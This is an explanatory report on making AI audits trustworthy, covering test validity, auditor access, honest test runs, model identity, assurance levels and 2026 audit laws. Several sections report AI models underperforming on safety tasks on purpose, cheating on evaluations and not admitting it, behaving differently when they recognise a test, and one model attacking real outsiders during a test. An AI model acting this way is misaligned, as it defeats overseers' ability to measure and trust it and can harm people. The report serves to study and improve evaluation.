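# Making AI Audits Verifiable: Reliable Evaluations, Private Access to Models and Data, and Hardware Proof of Results

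## What must be true for an AI audit to be trusted?

In an AI audit, an independent auditor examines a developer's claims about an AI system, or the developer's compliance with a rule, and reports a conclusion. A verifier, such as a regulator, an insurer, a hospital that wants to buy the software or another government, must then decide whether to believe the report. Company accounts, food factories and aircraft have gone through similar examinations for decades. AI differs in that the thing being examined is largely a file, which its owner can copy, alter or swap within minutes and usually has good commercial reasons to hide.

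The file holds a model's weights. A model is a program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that the model learns in training and that determine its output for a given input. Nobody can yet reliably predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, so auditors learn about it mostly by testing the model. The public uses the model as part of a larger system, in which developers add standing instructions that precede every conversation, filters that block some questions and answers, and connections to search engines and other tools. A model with the same weights can behave well in one system and badly in another.

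Auditors do two kinds of work that are easy to confuse. Evaluation measures something, such as how often a model helps people break into computer networks. Verification checks whether a stated claim is true. Most audits need both, because checking a claim about a model's behaviour takes a measurement, and then somebody has to check the measurement.

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help breaking into networks. An outside auditor reports six harmful answers to 10,000 such requests, or 0.6 in 1,000, so the claim appears to hold. A verifier can rely on this figure only if the tests measured the right thing, the auditor had enough access, the tests ran as stated, and the tested model is the one in use. If any one of these conditions fails, the figure may be worthless.

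### Four conditions

First, the tests themselves can be flawed, even if everyone is honest and access is unlimited. If the 10,000 requests are blunt one-line questions in English, the six failures describe a kind of request that few dangerous people make. People who really want to break into a network rephrase, split the job into innocent-looking pieces or pose as security staff, and the same model might fail once in fifty of those attempts. The marking can also be wrong. If the software that sorts answers into harmful and harmless misses half of the harmful ones, the real count is twelve, or 1.2 in 1,000, and the claim is false.

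An auditor's level of access limits what they can conclude from a result. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, and white-box access adds all the weights and the model's internal activity as it runs. Suppose a black-box auditor counts six failures in 10,000 requests. The model may almost never give harmful answers, or it may give them to 1 request in 50, which is 200 in 10,000, behind a filter that stops 97 percent of them. The auditor can't distinguish these cases from outside, but the second system is safe only while the filter stays on and nobody finds a wording that gets past it, and anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter. The developer's claim was about the model, so in the second case the auditor has confirmed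 a false claim. An auditor allowed to switch the filter off would have discovered this quickly.

The third condition, an honest run, matters because a secret model usually stays on the developer's own computers, so the test runs there too. A dishonest developer could delete awkward requests or edit the results. It could also cheat without falsifying anything, by repeating the test and reporting only the best run. If a model fails an average of 12 times in 10,000 requests, about one run in 22 will show six failures or fewer by luck. If the developer runs the test twenty times with fresh requests, the chance that at least one run comes out that well is about 61 percent.

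Identity, meaning that the audited system is the same as the deployed one, is the condition that readers of an audit report are most likely to take for granted. The developer may have given the auditor a specially cautious version, but a mismatch is probably more often unintentional. For example, a developer might retrain the model slightly a month after the audit to make it more helpful, and the new version might fail five times as often. A new standing instruction, a looser filter or access to one more tool can also raise the failure rate, even if the weights stay the same.

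Two old cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, help establish which test and which model an audit covered. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and the hash of a large file does not reveal its content. An auditor can therefore publish the hash of a secret set of test questions before the test and prove afterwards that nobody altered them. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file and that anyone can check with a matching public key, so it shows who vouched for exactly that file. Neither tool is enough alone, because a matching hash shows that two files are the same but not that the servers answering customers have loaded that file, and people can sign false statements.

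Engineers use hardware to connect the file with the computation. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and encrypts so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter what runs there. An attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software and data were loaded and, if the design supports it, the result.

### Where the research agenda comes from

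These conditions line up fairly well with a division that governance researchers already use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024; final version 2025) catalogues unsolved technical problems that hinder AI governance. It sorts them by the part of AI they concern (data, computing hardware, models and algorithms, or deployment) and by the ability that governance needs. Three of the six abilities bear directly on audits.

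Assessment is the ability to evaluate AI systems, both technically and for their wider effects on society. The catalogue lists two open problems in assessment, which are making evaluations reliable and measuring a system's effects once people use it. Access is the ability to interact with systems, including their internals, and to obtain relevant data without unacceptable loss of privacy. The open problems in access are letting outsiders examine models, training data and logs of users' conversations, and protecting the integrity of evaluators' test data. Verification is the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about a system's origins, capabilities and safety. The open problems in verification include checking what data went into a model, what a computing cluster was working on and whether a model has a stated property. They also include checking systems that keep changing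 and making audits themselves verifiable.

In the invented case, assessment covers how the 10,000 requests were chosen and marked, access covers the filter that the auditor could not switch off, and verification covers whether the test was run honestly and which model was tested. Separating the three is useful because progress on one does little for the others. For example, a much better test for harmful answers would leave a verifier just as unsure about who ran it and on which model.

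Many of the tools in the catalogue by Reuel and Bucknall's group are hypothetical, and the group does not claim that anyone can build them. The group also cautions that some of the goals conflict, since broad access to a system can weaken its security, and that hardware that makes the largest private AI projects visible to outsiders could also be used to watch individuals who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes.

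### How much assurance an audit can give

A verifier who receives an audit report needs to know how far to believe it, which research catalogues don't answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale for this. Miles Brundage, the corresponding author, works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of AI companies, and his many co-authors come from universities, policy institutes and testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Some of them would gain from the larger market for audits that the paper recommends.

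The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It borrows from accounting, where an auditor gives either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, and, at the top, from the verification of arms control treaties. At higher levels, an auditor spends more time, sees more and, most importantly, accepts fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
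|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with its filters on or off | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, internal safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any part of the company | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
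| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, physical testing of sample hardware | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs, and their dates for the two upper levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The work can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It cannot reveal abilities that take skill to draw out, systems that the company has not mentioned, or concealment of any kind. An AAL-1 auditor of the invented developer could send the 10,000 requests personally and repeat them with the filter off. That would go a long way towards sound tests and sufficient access, and it would stop the developer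 from picking the best of twenty runs. The auditor would still be taking the developer's word that customers get the same version. (What the paper terms black-box access at this level already includes next-word probabilities, so by the definitions above it is a light form of grey-box access.)

Brundage and colleagues nonetheless describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. Most outside assessments at the time relied on public information and publicly available products, and only some very recent ones had reached AAL-1. They concede that such an engagement would not count as an audit by the standards of some other industries. They still recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general, because they consider it better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they set AAL-2 as the near-term goal.

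AAL-2 auditors use the company's documents as a guide but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's internal evaluations, which would let them notice if it had reported only its favourable results. They also compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models, and this is the first level at which auditors check whether the two are the same. They still assume that the areas they sample are typical of the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so they would miss hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud.

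At AAL-3, trust shifts from the company to the monitoring equipment. The auditor can see every model and tracks the company's use of computing power over years, so it should catch most concealment. This depends on the monitoring working as intended and on at least one of the participating auditors being honest and competent. Compromised chips or collusion among several parties could defeat the audit, so a very suspicious verifier would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for that verifier and assumes an opponent with ample resources who takes every chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as an agreement between the United States and China on minimum safety standards. Even AAL-4 leaves some doubt, because there may be evasion techniques that nobody has thought of or unknown flaws in long-studied cryptography.

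In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, for three connected reasons. The hardest to overcome is completeness, because an auditor at these levels must know that nothing important is missing. That includes small acts, such as an employee switching off a safety feature or carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Proving that no such thing happened is far harder than examining what the company chooses to show. Rewards for whistleblowers would help. Strict accounting of computing power would also help by limiting how large an undisclosed model could be, but the methods for it are immature.

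The second obstacle, familiar to arms control negotiators, is that the information that would convince an outsider is often what the other side most needs to protect, or is hard to separate from it. Companies can vet auditors and divide the secrets among them. The technical alternatives had worked only on a small scale. Secure enclaves had hosted tests in which both sides kept their information secret, but only with small models and outside commercial use. Cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights still needed too much computation to be practical at scale. The remaining obstacle is that a finding at AAL-3 or AAL-4 has to stay true after the auditor reaches it, which requires monitoring that raises an alarm when a system changes, or auditors who work inside the company.

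An audit can have a high level and still reach a conclusion that isn't relevant. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about what it examined but wrong about what matters. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and a favourable finding about the best-behaved one is little evidence about the rest. A company can also guard its public interface well while leaving the stored weights exposed. They conclude that auditors should examine the whole company. That makes sense for a regulator worried about catastrophe, but a hospital that only wants to know whether the 1-in-1,000 claim is true would be paying for much more than it asked about. The level is also a rather coarse signal for such a buyer, because it grades time, access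 and method together and does not show which of the four conditions is the weak one in a particular audit.

### Who now asks for audits

Lawmakers began to require audits while these technical questions were still open. Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to have an outside audit. The Illinois requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers that fail to have the audit done face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation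 and $3 million for each later one.

The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk. Most of those rules concern the developer's own published safety framework. If the framework set a limit of 1 harmful answer in 1,000, an auditor might check only that the developer had measured the rate and acted on the result. The audit could go further, because the same part of the Act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so whether such statements are true falls within the audit's scope. The Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

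Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors in California but leave audits optional. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to be registered from 1 January 2029, and it forbids auditors to evaluate their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". Developers have some reason to hire one, because its audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of a lawsuit over harm from a model.

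The state originally had until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for that credential, according to CalMatters' record of the bill, *SB 813* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, moved this deadline up to 1 May 2027 and set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for work on the register of auditors. In November an expert panel that Newsom had convened went further and recommended mandatory testing by licensed auditors, though its recommendations are not law. The panel also suggested that state officials might assign the auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. One reason to assign them is that auditors feel a soft pressure to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to testimony that Rif Saurous, a METR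 employee, gave to the state senate.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord promising four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses that the accord is not legally binding and carries no penalties. At a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

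The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their own general-purpose models if those models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must use state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures, and must document that testing. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a step beyond self-reported compliance, towards making companies demonstrate that their processes work.

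None of these texts specifies how an auditor would establish the 1-in-1,000 claim. Illinois asks for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for AI models. California's registered auditors must refer to standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, but the best-known of these for AI cover how an organisation manages risk more than how to count harmful answers. The White House accord sets no detailed technical standard for what auditors must test.

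The Illinois General Assembly granted auditors access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for their task, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit clause lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying and require that review take place at its own premises. It does not mention model weights or any particular depth of access to a model. It also does not specify who runs the tests, on whose computers, or what evidence should show that the reported run was the only one.

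The widest gap may be identity, meaning whether the system in use is still the one that was audited. The Illinois audit is annual, but Brundage and colleagues expect that changes to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. The Illinois Act also requires developers to publish a new transparency report when they release a "substantially modified" model, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

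## When does a test result say something reliable about a model?

A model that completes a task in a test can do that task. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have worded the request badly, withheld a tool the model needed or marked a correct answer as wrong. A behavioural test, which judges a model only by what it does, therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do. A harmful answer likewise proves that the model can produce it, but a test that finds none is only weak evidence that the model can't produce one.

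The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, reports on an experiment in which OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. The model met about 10 percent of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and about 16 percent on the others. An auditor who ran only the safety version would have underestimated its ability by more than a third. Marcus Williams, speaking for the researchers, saw no evidence of a strategy and suggested that the model may find such tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them openly. Whatever the motive, the 10 percent score was only a lower bound on the model's ability.

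### How many clean answers are enough?

The claim in the invented case is about a rate, and statistics can put an upper bound on a rate if the test requests are a random sample of the requests that matter. Suppose the model fails at a true rate *p* and the auditor sends *n* independent requests. The chance that every answer is harmless is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. For a bound of 0.001, *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000. In general, if all *n* answers are harmless, the bound is about 3/*n*.

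The hypothetical auditor found six failures in 10,000 requests, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.2 in 1,000. Even if the tests were perfect, this result would fall just short of establishing the claim at that level, whereas four or fewer failures would have been enough.

Independent requests are hard to get because writing 3,000 different ones is slow. An auditor might instead write 100 templates and make 30 variants of each by changing the names, the target software and the phrasing. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others from the same template, so each extra variant adds less information than a new request would. Suppose the correlation between answers within a template is 0.2, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of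 variants per template and ρ is the correlation. Here it is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 3,000 requests therefore provide as much information as about 3,000 / 6.8, or 440, independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 0.7 percent, seven times the claimed limit.

More variants would hardly help, because with 100 templates and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample can never exceed 100 / 0.2 = 500. More templates would help, but at 30 variants each the auditor would need about 680 of them, or 20,400 requests. A test with no failures also contains no information about how failures cluster, so the auditor has to take the correlation from earlier tests or guess it.

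Repeating the same request measures how often the model fails on that request. Models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and give a harmful answer the next time. If 64 repeats produce no harmful answers, the auditor can bound the failure rate for that request at about 4.6 percent, but has learned almost nothing about other requests.

All these bounds assume that users pick their requests the way the auditor did, but someone determined to get a harmful answer keeps rewording the request until something works. Even if each attempt has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63 percent after a thousand independent attempts and 95 percent after three thousand, and software can send them automatically. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal and try kinds of request that no test template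 covers. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse and share it, and the model's failure rate on that wording is close to 1. The statistical bound therefore applies only to ordinary users. An auditor can report how long a team of a given skill needed to find a failure by deliberately searching for one. If the team found none, that is again evidence about the team's limits as well as the model's.

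### Leaked questions and faulty marking

The arithmetic is also valid only if the questions are new to the model and the answers are marked correctly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents how both conditions failed for SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of programming ability. This benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models, contains 500 real bugs from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and it passes if its own fix satisfies a set of hidden automatic checks.

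OpenAI had built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. In the later audit, it took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found material faults in 59.4 percent of the 138. In 35.5 percent, the checks required specific implementation details, so they rejected fixes that worked. For example, one problem's checks required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the checks covered features that the description had left out. Another 5.1 percent had assorted other faults.

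OpenAI audited only the problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so most of the gap between that and a perfect score may have been due to the marking.

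The second fault, contamination, means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. OpenAI suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden checks required an option that the task description did not mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the option as a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three developers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) over 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original human repair or exact details of the problem text. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them while asking questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The results show that each model had seen some of the benchmark, but OpenAI did not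 measure how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI competes on this benchmark and so has a reason to dislike it now that progress has slowed, but it published worked examples that others can check. The research group Epoch AI reached a similar verdict, labeling the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Strict marking lowers scores and leaked answers raise them, and nobody can correct the total by a known amount. Leaks also make a score unreliable as a lower bound on ability, because a correct answer from memory does not show that the model could solve a new problem of the same kind. In a safety test, a leak can make the model look better behaved than it is, because a model trained on the auditor's 3,000 requests may have learned to refuse exactly those. Test-makers can password-protect their files and add distinctive strings so that developers can filter them out of training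 data. Questions that the developer never sees are safer still, but they are difficult to use on a model that is itself secret.

Errors in the hypothetical auditor's marking software also change the sample size the auditor needs. If the software catches only half of the harmful answers, 3,000 clean verdicts only support a limit of about 2 in 1,000 on the true rate, and the auditor needs 6,000 to support the claim. If the software wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, it would report about ten failures in 10,000 requests even for a model that gave no harmful answers. False alarms are easier to handle, because a person can reread ten flagged answers in minutes. To estimate how many harmful answers the software misses, the auditor has to include some already known to be harmful and count how many it catches.

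### Shortcuts, wording and tools

A model can also pass a test by breaking its rules. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. All five sometimes broke the rules, for instance by looking up answers online (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). Stronger models did not cheat more than weaker ones, so AISI attributes the differences mainly to training. Asking the models afterwards was a weak check, because they admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

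This is a problem with the evidence as much as with the models, because a forbidden shortcut counts as a success on a score sheet. AISI found the cases through human review and an AI monitor that read the records of each run. It measured how many cases the monitor missed by testing it on examples that staff had found by hand, and it still treats its counts as lower bounds. An auditor who receives only the scores can't make these checks.

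Small differences in set-up also affect results. In the GPT-6 Astra experiment, adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap between the two framings by half. Models that act on a computer also depend on a scaffold, the program that gives them tools and returns the results. Epoch AI warns readers of its SWE-bench Verified scores that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, and it uses only the 484 of 500 problems that it could validate on its own machines. Two scores under the same benchmark's name may therefore come from different tests. For the 1-in-1,000 claim, the auditor would have to test with the standing instructions, filters and tools that customers get, and state what they were. Even then, the test would not cover an attacker who builds a better scaffold than the auditor had.

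### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, has become common enough that auditors have to assume it in the strongest models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a risk assessment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public sibling, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledged more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

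Counting only the cases where a model writes that it is being tested probably understates how often models recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that in AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 percent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its tests of models before release, several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

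Ordinary training may be part of the cause. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task would be graded or overseen as they went through training meant only to make them more capable. The increase appeared in safety tests, ability tests and games, so it was not just a reaction to clumsy safety tests.

Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they think they are being watched. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed signals inside the model that the company associated with fake or suspicious content, the model voiced less awareness of being tested and in some cases misbehaved more. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result from research on scheming, in which deleting the test-aware parts of a model's reasoning led to more covert behaviour.

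The best comparison with real use found the reverse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six OpenAI models heeded warnings in a test and in similar decisions from anonymised records of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), even though the models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and only 5 to 24 percent of real ones.

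The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but in 22.8 percent of runs where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because a model that takes a warning for a planted trick will ignore it. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models that they were in an evaluation, the success rate did not change significantly, but telling them a right or wrong purpose moved it substantially up or down. The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and six models from one company are a small sample.

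*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a smaller experiment that fits this pattern. peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The added line hints at the purpose of the test as well as its existence, so the result does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows how awareness of a test can spoil a comparison between models. Without the line, the newer model cheats a little over half as often as the older one, and with it about an eighth as often.

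A model's awareness that it is being tested does not by itself show that it behaved differently, or in which direction, or that it meant to deceive. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent mechanism in Sonnet 4.5, in which recognising a test made the model's ethical principles more salient. It still considered this a problem, because it could not rule out that awareness explained some of the low rates of deception it had measured. With awareness suppressed, the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors.

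Misbehaviour in a test keeps most of its value as evidence even if the model thought the test was a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an Anthropic model attacked real outsiders during an AISI test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model believed the setting was simulated.

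Test awareness weakens good results more than bad ones. If the model recognised the test in 80 percent of the auditor's 3,000 requests, the rate at which Opus 4.6 identified evaluations, and those answers counted for nothing, only 600 answers would remain. The upper bound would then be about 0.5 percent, five times the claimed limit. This is a worst case, and the real loss is probably smaller, since many answers given under suspicion are presumably typical of normal behaviour. But the auditor can't tell how many without measuring how awareness changes the answers.

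More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they become outdated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges the limits of fixed tests, and Infobae's account of it explains that a setting that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can even recognize replays of real conversations as tests if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. OpenAI still finds fixed tests useful for comparing models and noticing when one gets worse. It combines them with monitoring of real use and with AI auditors that use a lot of computing power to look for failures.

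### Testing the tests

Researchers can't tell how often a test is wrong about a model unless they know what the model would do outside the test. To address this, they build models with a hidden property and ask auditors who haven't been told what the property is to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim: to get high scores from the automated judges used in its training by exploiting their known biases. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three identified the aim by studying the model's internals, behaviour and training data. The fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not. The result is encouraging, but a verifier can infer little from it about the next audit, because the study used only one model, the teams knew that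 something was probably wrong, and there was no harmless model on which they could have raised a false alarm.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues later gave the same task to an AI system that investigates models by itself. A single investigation found the hidden aim 13 percent of the time, and pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised that to 42 percent. A single audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model has no hidden aim, and repeating the whole audit can help more than lengthening it.

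In December 2025, AISI used a game to test ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which it describes as deliberate underperformance in a test. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify those models. Training the models briefly on the test task brought out the underperformers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Brief training is therefore more useful to an auditor who mainly wants to know what a model can do than to one who has to report whether it underperformed on purpose.

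The same approach could check the invented audit. Someone could build twenty models that give harmful answers to 1 request in 200, mix them with ordinary ones and hand them all to the auditor. If the correlation really is 0.2, the test with 100 templates should miss about one in nine of the bad models. If it missed half of them, the auditor would have assumed too little clustering or chosen the wrong requests. A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in ordinary training, so the trial would not be conclusive.

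Outsiders can also review a developer's tests directly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, beginning in December 2026, in which staff from the nonprofit laboratory work at OpenAI and examine how well its internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and many records of past runs. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce also may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI. It will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, following AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for documenting the conditions under which evaluators work.

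Such standards cover the evaluator's independence better than they cover the statistics. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, protect them from gaming, make their procedures reproducible where feasible, and safeguard both construct validity (whether a test measures the intended concept) and ecological validity (whether its result holds in real use). For the invented claim, a usable report would also have to give the number of templates and the number of requests, the marking software's measured error rates, every run including discarded ones, and the effect of telling the model that it is being tested. Even detailed documents omit this last item. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 measures how common awareness is but offers little or no estimate of how it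 changes the model's behaviour.

### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor might look at a model's internal activity, because the model may behave differently in a test than elsewhere and its written reasoning often leaves out any suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that more capable models will probably be better at concealing it. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, Anthropic turned down an internal signal and saw the model's behaviour change, which gave evidence of cause and effect that reading the model's answers could not have provided.

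Nobody knows how accurate these methods are on a model like Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator review each record of an automated audit using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of the records scored 6 or more, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models. The rise is informative if the method errs equally on all four models. The 43 percent figure itself is harder to interpret, because the judge's mistakes can't be counted without an independent record of when the model was aware. cheema also finds the wording of the published results too unclear to establish how common awareness was. Results from suppressing a signal are ambiguous too, since a model made less alert to fake content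 may also become less careful about real deception.

Researchers can measure these errors using models with planted properties, and the results so far are mixed. Internal methods helped teams find the hidden aim in the Anthropic trial, but no method in AISI's game detected sandbagging reliably. The invented developer's auditor could reasonably use internal readings to decide which of the 3,000 clean answers to distrust and retest. But nobody has yet measured the error rates of these readings well enough for the auditor to subtract those answers from the total and quote a corrected bound.

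## How can the effects of AI on society be measured?

Suppose an auditor establishes that a developer's model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help breaking into networks. A regulator still wouldn't know how many networks people will break into with the model's help. That depends on how many people ask, whether they can use the answer, whether they could have found the same information elsewhere, and how well the targets defend themselves. A rival model that gives harmful answers half as often, but has ten times as many users making these requests, would give five times as many harmful answers.

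Other effects depend on people and institutions in the same way. A model may explain fractions well, but pupils who use it to do their homework may learn less. A model that does well on medical exam questions may not help a patient who leaves out the important symptom. A faster office tool's effect on jobs depends on whether employers use the saved time to cut staff or to take on more work. In their catalogue of open problems, Reuel and colleagues call a model's performance in isolation an imperfect proxy for its impact in everyday use. They find that structured, effective methods for measuring that impact are still missing.

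### What a benchmark score can support

Conclusions about the world drawn from a benchmark score depend on both construct validity (the test measures the intended concept) and ecological validity (the result holds in real use). For example, a typing test can measure typing speed accurately but still be a poor guide to how much a secretary gets done in a noisy office.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading research conferences. One of their worked examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems that its creators offered as a probe of "informal reasoning ability". Solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model can fail one because it multiplied wrongly. The creators gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark, so scores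 from different testers may not be comparable. Models also did much worse on new questions of the same type, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but the score lacks construct validity as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

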